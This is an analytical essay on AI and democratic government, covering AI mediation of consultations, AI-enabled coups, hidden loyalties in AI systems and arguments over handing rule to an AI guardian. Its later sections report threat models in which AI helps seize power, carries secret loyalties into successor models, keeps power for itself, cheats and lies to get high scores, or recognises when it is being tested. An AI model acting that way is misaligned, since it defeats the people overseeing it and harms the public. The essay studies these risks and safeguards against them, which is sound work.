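Suppose a council asks five residents whether to close a shopping street to cars. All five would accept closing it at weekends, and three would accept closing it for good. An AI mediator looking for the broadest agreement would propose weekends. But a council that had already decided on permanent closure could keep the same voting rule and tell the AI to draft only statements that include permanent closure. The residents would still rank the drafts, criticise the winner and perhaps get a fairer-sounding revision. The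 council could then use their genuine votes to announce that most residents supported closing the street for good.

Someone other than the council should therefore choose, or at least approve, the AI's instructions. A panel with supporters and opponents of the closure could do this before the discussion starts, and any resident could ask to see the drafts that lost.

Publishing a group statement helps because everyone can read and dispute the same text. A private chatbot can tell a shopkeeper that the closure will bring more customers and tell a delivery driver that it probably won't happen. Neither learns what the other heard, so neither can point out the contradiction. Publishing every conversation would expose private details. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts partly for that reason, and partly because they feared people could use them to train more persuasive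 AI. A campaign could avoid both problems by publishing only the instructions it gives its chatbot.

Giving both sides the same AI would help less than it seems. A volunteer who spends 14 minutes on each conversation can manage about four an hour, while an AI can hold as many at once as its owner will pay for. If both campaigns used equally persuasive AI but one could afford ten times as many conversations, voters would mostly hear from that one. The company that supplies both sides could also decide which positions its model will argue for. That choice is much harder for voters to see than campaign spending, which candidates in many countries must declare.

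Finally, officials should have a duty to respond. They could be required to accept or reject each recommendation within, say, 90 days and publish their reasons, but they shouldn't have to obey a few hundred people whom nobody elected. The California order would be much stronger with a duty like this. The drawback is that people would have more reason to manipulate a consultation that officials have to answer.

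Random selection is a good protection against that. Suppose a lobby recruits 1,000 supporters, with or without AI. If they all joined an open consultation with 2,700 other people, they would make up 27% of the participants. If the government instead picked 447 people at random from 20 million adults, there would be only about a 2% chance of picking any of the lobby's supporters. The lobby could still try to persuade the people chosen, so organisers might keep their names private until the process was over.

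### What nobody has tested

No study has shown that AI mediation improved a binding national decision. In Taiwan, nobody can compare the anti-fraud act with the law the legislature would have passed without the assembly. No experiment has followed people long enough to learn whether their government's use of AI to consult them made them safer, healthier or better off. The Habermas Machine experiments measured whether people liked a statement and whether their opinions changed, but a group can agree on a policy that fails.

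Nobody has tested the two uses of AI against each other either. In the British experiments, no outside campaign tried to influence the groups while they deliberated. Researchers could add one by letting some members of each group talk to a persuasive chatbot the evening before, then checking whether the mediator's statement moved towards the chatbot's side.

Local government would be a practical place to study how AI mediation affects people's lives. Forty councils planning to redesign their bus routes could agree to be split at random, with half using AI mediation and half their normal consultation. Two years later, researchers could compare how many people took the bus, how long they waited and whether residents who lost the argument thought the decision was fair.

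## Who would hold power, and can people live well without it?

Even a council that consults its residents perfectly can fail them if it is too weak to run the buses they chose or if nothing makes it keep its word. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson base a theory of liberty on these two dangers. Gangs or rigid local customs control people's lives where the state is too weak, and the state itself controls them where it is too strong. People are free only in the corridor between, where the state can enforce the law and society is organised enough to restrain the state.

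Staying in the corridor takes constant effort, because each time the state gains a new power, people need a new way to check it. Ancient Athens built up its courts and public offices, but its citizens could also banish a politician for ten years by scratching his name on pieces of pottery. The theory is easier to apply to the past than to the future, because the clearest evidence that a society is strong enough to restrain its state usually comes after it has done so.

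### Out of the corridor on either side

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They use the term for AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They think AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction, and they name the two failures after Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's term for the state.

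A "despotic Leviathan" is a state that uses AI to watch and control everyone. Governments can regulate only what they can measure, which is why they keep birth registers and make companies publish accounts. With AI, officials could analyse payments, messages and camera footage as they come in, and predict what particular people will do.

An "absent Leviathan" is a state that loses its authority because private groups get more out of AI than it does. People could use AI to invent false identities or hide money in structures too complicated for tax inspectors to follow. Billions of AI agents could also do so much business that officials lose track of it. Bullock and colleagues see electronic payments as both strengthening and weakening state control, since they helped to suppress black markets in countries like India while cryptocurrencies opened new ways to launder money.

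Both failures could happen in the same country. A government might know what every cleaner earns but not what a large AI company is doing. The theory treats society as a counterweight to the state, but much of the power that AI gives to "society" may go to a few companies that ordinary people can't control either. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, warns that such companies could cut off a whole country's access to essential software, much as a union can call a national strike. He wants strong competition policy to prevent this, and thinks "who controls those who control the AI" matters more than whether humans control AI.

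A dispute in early 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell which side of the corridor is closer. Anthropic refused to sign a contract with the US Department of Defense unless the department promised not to use the company's AI for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. An under-secretary complained that the company wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". The department then labelled Anthropic a threat to its supply chain, which would have forced companies such as Amazon and Google to stop doing business with Anthropic. Anthropic sued. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) reported in May that the two sides were still arguing in court and in private talks.

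It is reasonable to worry about despotism when a government punishes a company for refusing to help it spy on citizens, and about a weak state when a private company sets terms for an elected government's army. Congress could have eased both concerns by writing the limits on surveillance into law instead of leaving them to a company or a department.

### A clerk, an agency and an electorate

Bullock and colleagues look for the same dangers at three levels of government, beginning with the individual official's decision. They expect AI to make many such decisions more cheaply and often better. America's tax authority, for example, audits many low-paid workers who claim a tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for its rule-based software to check. These audits fall heavily on Black single mothers. More capable AI could consider a claimant's circumstances and also check the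 complicated returns of the rich.

AI may reject people's claims without explaining why, and nobody can punish it as they could a dishonest clerk. Good decisions also help only if people act on them. In one field trial, software correctly identified fraudulent firms, but the tax department responded slowly and inconsistently because it had no process for following up.

AI could fill each post in an agency's existing hierarchy, or a single system could replace the hierarchy and run as many copies of itself as it needed. The second design might be faster, but Bullock and colleagues think concentrated control may be its most serious danger. A minister who wants to deny benefits to the government's critics has to get thousands of caseworkers to cooperate, whereas with a single system, one person might only have to change its instructions.

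The third level is democratic feedback, through which voters tell the government what to do. Researchers have begun to test "digital twins", AI models that predict how a particular citizen would vote. Bullock and colleagues suggest that if your twin represented you correctly in 99% of cases, you could reasonably let it act for you when you lacked the time or knowledge to act yourself. They also worry that people would lose something valuable if they stopped taking part.

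Even 99% accuracy may not be enough if the twins' errors mostly favor one side. Suppose that 505,000 of a million citizens support a new railway, and the twins misreport the views of 10,000 people. If the errors are split evenly between the two sides, the railway still wins. If all 10,000 are supporters recorded as opponents, support falls to 495,000 and the railway loses.

Bullock and colleagues propose technical safeguards, agencies in which people keep meaningful oversight of AI, and rules that officials can adapt as they learn. Under some of the technical proposals, a benefits office could confirm that a claimant earns less than the limit without seeing her bank statements, and a website could check that a user is an adult without learning his name. Bullock and colleagues also praise Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that favours corrections supported by people from different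 political sides and runs on published code.

These remedies suit a government that wants to stay in the corridor much better than one that is trying to leave it. A ruler who plans to spy on the opposition won't choose software that stops him, so courts, legislators or voters have to require such software while they still can.

### Seizing power with fewer helpers

A country could also leave the corridor suddenly. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state. Even dictators depend on soldiers and officials, and a coup can fail if some of them refuse to take part or reveal the plot. Someone with sufficiently capable AI could seize power without most of them.

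A plot's need for many helpers has protected people even when each helper was fairly likely to obey. Suppose a plot needs 20 officers, and each has a 10% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is only 12% (0.9²⁰). If AI does the work of 18 of them, that chance rises to 81% (0.9²). These numbers are only an illustration, because real officers influence one another.

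Forethought's report summary, *AI-enabled coups*, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the people most likely to attempt a coup using AI, and warns that they could succeed even in an established democracy. They might openly build an AI workforce loyal only to them, or give AI a secret loyalty that inspectors can't easily find. A few people might also have sole access to AI that is unusually good at planning, cyberattacks or designing weapons.

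Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies and governments agree on rules against using AI for a coup and build those rules into the systems. They also recommend that independent experts inspect AI for hidden loyalties. They say that several groups, not just one office or company, should have access to the most powerful systems, and that armies should buy AI from more than one supplier. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute, Davidson also discussed allowing some capabilities only for approved uses and using AI to protect checks and balances.

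The safeguards against secret loyalties may be the most urgent, because an AI system that helps to train its successors could pass its loyalty on to them. They are also hard to make reliable, since an inspector has to find something that its makers tried to hide. A plotter may also lose control of the AI. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it with that power and can't easily use other people to supervise it, so a misaligned system could keep the power for itself.

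Scott Alexander doubts that dividing control among a few people is enough. In *Against Against Handover*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he argues that even if the president, the speaker of the House and the heads of the armed forces all had to approve any order to military AI, they could agree to rule together. He can imagine requiring a majority of voters to approve each order, but doesn't expect anyone to do it.

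Giving everyone equally powerful AI has problems too. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but is giving his own views, argues that power is badly balanced if any malicious individual can easily harm thousands of people. He wants power to have several centres, none able to dominate the rest, and compares this to the solar system, where moons orbit planets and planets orbit the sun. He also wants every high-stakes action by an AI agent to be traceable to a responsible person or organisation.

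Alexander proposes building AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy instead of to any person. They would obey an elected government but refuse to help it cancel the next election. He calls this "Kemalist AI", presumably after the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of the republic that Mustafa Kemal Atatürk founded. The comparison is somewhat troubling because that army forced four elected governments out of office between 1960 and 1997, each time claiming to protect the republic. Under Alexander's plan, the AI would have to decide when a government has become undemocratic enough to disobey.

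### The case for a benevolent guardian

If AI is already the last line of defence against a tyrant, should it govern as well? Alexander thinks perhaps it should. He distinguishes *handover*, in which AI rules because that serves people's interests, from *successionism*, the belief that AI should replace people even against their interests. He rejects successionism.

Alexander sees the state as "a service provider" that supplies things like public order and help for the poor. If robots collected rubbish more safely than people do, a sensible town would use robots, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to legislators. Others who share his concern with outcomes say they value today's institutions only as ways of making good decisions. If much more capable AI would make better decisions, they see little reason to keep those institutions.

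He asks readers to imagine a presidential election between four leading American politicians and an AI candidate that can't lie, wants only to serve people, and takes advice when it lacks expertise. Its policies are closer to the reader's own than any other candidate's. People usually answer that the AI would turn out to have a hidden flaw. That is a good reason for caution in practice, but it doesn't answer whether they would object to the AI if it had no such flaw.

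The best case for guardianship is partly that the realistic alternative is worse than today's democracy, since human rulers with AI armies could become tyrants whom nobody can remove. It is also that better government would prevent a great deal of suffering. If a guardian ended a famine or cured a disease ten years sooner, many people would be alive who otherwise wouldn't be, and they might not mind much that no human minister was responsible.

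The last claim is that most people would give up very little. A reader of Forethought's newsletter argues that the vast majority already have no real political power, and that running one's own life is different from controlling a society's biggest decisions. A nurse in a city of a million has almost no chance of deciding an election, but she chooses where to live, whom to marry and what to believe. A guardian could leave her all those choices and perhaps give her more money and time to enjoy them.

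One vote almost never decides an election, but millions of votes together can remove a government, which weakens this claim. The nurse benefits from that power whether or not her own vote was needed. If voters lost it, she would lose this protection, even with every choice in her private life unchanged.

Alexander's five proposals also differ greatly in how much power people would lose. Voters could dismiss an AI president at the next election. In his "parliament of angels", each citizen has an AI representative and can overrule it. In the most extreme proposal, people would ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it saw fit. Someone might happily accept an AI president with a four-year term but refuse the godlike AI, because only the president would leave people able to change course.

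### Living on someone else's goodwill

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026), a science writer who moved to San Francisco in the autumn of 2026, reports that many people there regard the godlike version as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a leading AI company told her that he saw no alternative to AI rule once superintelligence arrived, and that at least it was better than everyone dying. She fears that people would become "the comfortably maintained inhabitants of a civilisation" whose direction they no longer choose. She asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity agreed to it.

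Her account is a newcomer's impression of one city, so it can't show how common the view is. Ball describes a similar view in a Harvard lecture, published as OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, and says people mostly whisper it or leave it unsaid. He answers that people built civilisation and should go on directing it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* agrees with this aim but criticises him for offering no attractive picture of what people would do with their control. It also points out that some of his remedies would restrict knowledge of AI to a trusted few, which could concentrate power even though the remedies are meant to keep people from losing it.

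In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit describes more precisely what Teslo's comfortable inhabitants would lack. He defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in your life whenever they like. A slave with a kind master isn't free, even if the master never gives an order. Similarly, a tenant whose landlord could evict her tomorrow may live undisturbed for years, but she will probably hesitate to complain about the damp.

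A defender of guardianship can reply that the tenant is careful only because her landlord might change his mind. If the guardian's goodwill could never fail, nobody would have to flatter the guardian or keep quiet. Pettit would still object, because he thinks it matters that people can look one another in the eye as equals. Readers who care only about how life feels won't be persuaded, so for them the objection depends on whether the guardian's goodwill can be guaranteed.

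Pettit's usual remedy is to give people ways to contest what the powerful do, but that may not work against a ruler far cleverer than they are. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, observes that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and the ruled have comparable minds. A voter who can see through a minister's excuse for raising bus fares may have no way to tell whether a guardian's 10,000-page economic plan serves her interests, even if she has the right to challenge it.

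John Stuart Mill also argued, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), that people need to govern themselves in order to develop. He thought that even under an all-wise and well-meaning despot they would become passive, because people have little reason to think about public affairs if their thoughts can't change anything. A guardian could let people run their own towns and make their own mistakes, but if it stepped in whenever a mistake looked serious, they would be practising only on decisions that didn't matter.

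The evidence that self-government makes people happier is mixed. Bruno Frey and Alois Stutzer reported in 2000 that Swiss residents were more satisfied with life in cantons where citizens had more say through referendums. The benefit was smaller for foreigners, who shared in the policies but couldn't vote, which suggested that taking part was valuable in itself. But in 2008, Dorn and colleagues used newer data and found no robust link.

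Bhutan under King Jigme Singye Wangchuck, who reigned from 1972 to 2006, comes close to a real case of benevolent guardianship. Life expectancy rose by about twenty years during his reign. He then pressed the country to adopt parliamentary democracy, arguing that it couldn't count on every future king being a good one, although many of his subjects said they would rather keep the king. But around 1990, roughly 100,000 people from the Nepali-speaking minority, who had no way to remove him from power, fled or were driven out. That is a reason to doubt that his rule was benevolent.

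### When nobody can replace the ruler

The Bhutanese king's argument applies even if people care only about their welfare, so it doesn't depend on any theory of freedom. Some invented numbers show how strong it is.

Suppose a guardian starts out good and has a 1% chance each year of turning bad. It might misunderstand what people want, a hacker might alter it, or its aims might drift as it trains its successors. The chance that it is still good after a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If nobody can remove it once it has turned bad, people would spend an average of about 37 years of that century under bad rule (the matching numbers are a coincidence).

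Now suppose that the guardian is no wiser or kinder than before, but people can replace a bad one after five years on average. Good rule lasts 100 years on average, so bad rule takes up 5 out of every 105 years, or about 5% of the time.

| Yearly chance of turning bad | Chance of still being good after 100 years | Share of the century under bad rule if nobody can replace the guardian | Long-run share under bad rule if people can replace it in five years |
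|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 37% | 37% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 81% | 20% |

Over a century, an irreplaceable guardian has to be about ten times as reliable as a replaceable one to be bad for the same 5% of the time. Over a thousand years, an irreplaceable guardian with a 0.1% yearly risk of turning bad would be bad for more than a third of the time, while the share for a replaceable one would stay at 5%.

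Nobody knows the yearly risk, but today it would surely be higher than 1%. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training AI, says in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that current training produces models that increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. He thinks that if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like 50%, so a guardian might be bad from its first day.

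The central practical issue is *lock-in*, in which an arrangement becomes so entrenched that later generations can't change it. Someone who cares only about welfare and someone who prizes self-government can agree that people must be able to undo a mistake, even if they agree on little else. They can also keep arguing about the best form of government, and change their minds, as long as nobody has made the choice permanent.

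Human rulers have never been able to lock in their rule completely, partly because they die. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors began to release more than a million prisoners. An AI ruler wouldn't have to die, and neither would an AI army that a human ruler had trained to enforce his wishes after his death. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports that Teslo worries a permanent transfer of authority would take choices away from people who aren't born yet. A referendum wouldn't solve that problem, since those people couldn't vote in it.

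### What the guardian's defenders can reply

Defenders can question the constant 1%, because software, unlike a king's heirs, can be copied exactly, and a guardian could check each copy against the original. Most of the danger may come at the start. If there were a 10% chance that the guardian was bad from the start and almost none that it would change later, the chance of good rule would be 90% after one year and still about 90% after a thousand. Very thorough testing before the handover would then matter more than a way to replace the guardian afterwards. But these tests would share the weakness of tests of law-following AI, because the guardian might recognise that it was being tested.

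Their strongest reply is that democracy may not stay correctable either. Alexander writes that the defenders of freedom have to win every time, while a would-be dictator "only needs to win once". Suppose a country elects a bad government seven times in a century, and each has a 5% chance of ending free elections for good. Free elections would then have about a 70% chance of surviving the century (0.95⁷). If AI soldiers and police raised each bad government's chance of ending them to 50%, their chance of survival would fall below 1%. On those numbers, people who refuse a guardian to keep their power to correct mistakes would almost certainly lose that power anyway.

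This is a good argument for taking AI armies away from the personal control of politicians, but a much weaker one for letting AI govern. Military AI that refused to help anyone cancel an election would reduce the 50% without deciding tax rates or school curriculums, and voters could still remove the people who did decide them. Alexander treats this limited arrangement as a form of handover too, and he is right that people would be relying on the AI's values, though for much less than if AI governed.

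A defender could also make the guardian replaceable, perhaps by ending its authority every five years unless voters renewed it. A fixed term helps only if something can enforce it. Roman dictators normally held office for at most six months, and for centuries they stepped down. Then Sulla, who had a loyal army, took the post without a time limit, and Caesar, who had one too, became dictator for life. A guardian that controlled the police, the power grid and the courts could also ignore the end of its term, so people would need to keep control of some of these.

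If the guardian is easy to dismiss, a group planning a coup could dismiss it. If one official can switch it off, the plotters need to control only that official. Requiring 51% of adults to agree would make a plot much harder, but it would also make it much harder to respond to a guardian that has begun to do harm and can influence what those adults read. Requiring agreement from several separate bodies, such as a court, a legislature and a randomly chosen panel of citizens, might be a reasonable compromise, though nobody has tested this against a ruler cleverer than all three.

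Some people reject the terms of this debate. Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* argues that talk of good and evil "machine gods" leaves out information people need to make decisions now, and calls both the utopian and the catastrophic forecasts unconvincing. The same questions about power arise on a much smaller scale when a city lets AI run its benefits office. The city could give the system control for three years, keep enough trained staff to take over, and have them run the office without AI for a few weeks each year. If the staff couldn't run it, the council would know that its decision was becoming hard to reverse.

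At the level of whole societies, the companies building the most advanced AI have no such plan. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported on 4 December that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had rejected claims that he wanted people to surrender control to AI, and that researchers at other companies had also publicly opposed a handover. Mowshowitz thinks they are sincere but haven't found a lasting alternative. The only one he knows of that isn't at least as bad as a handover is not to build superintelligent AI. That would leave later generations free to decide differently, but it would have the drawbacks of any slowdown, including delayed cures, and rival companies and governments would have to agree to it.
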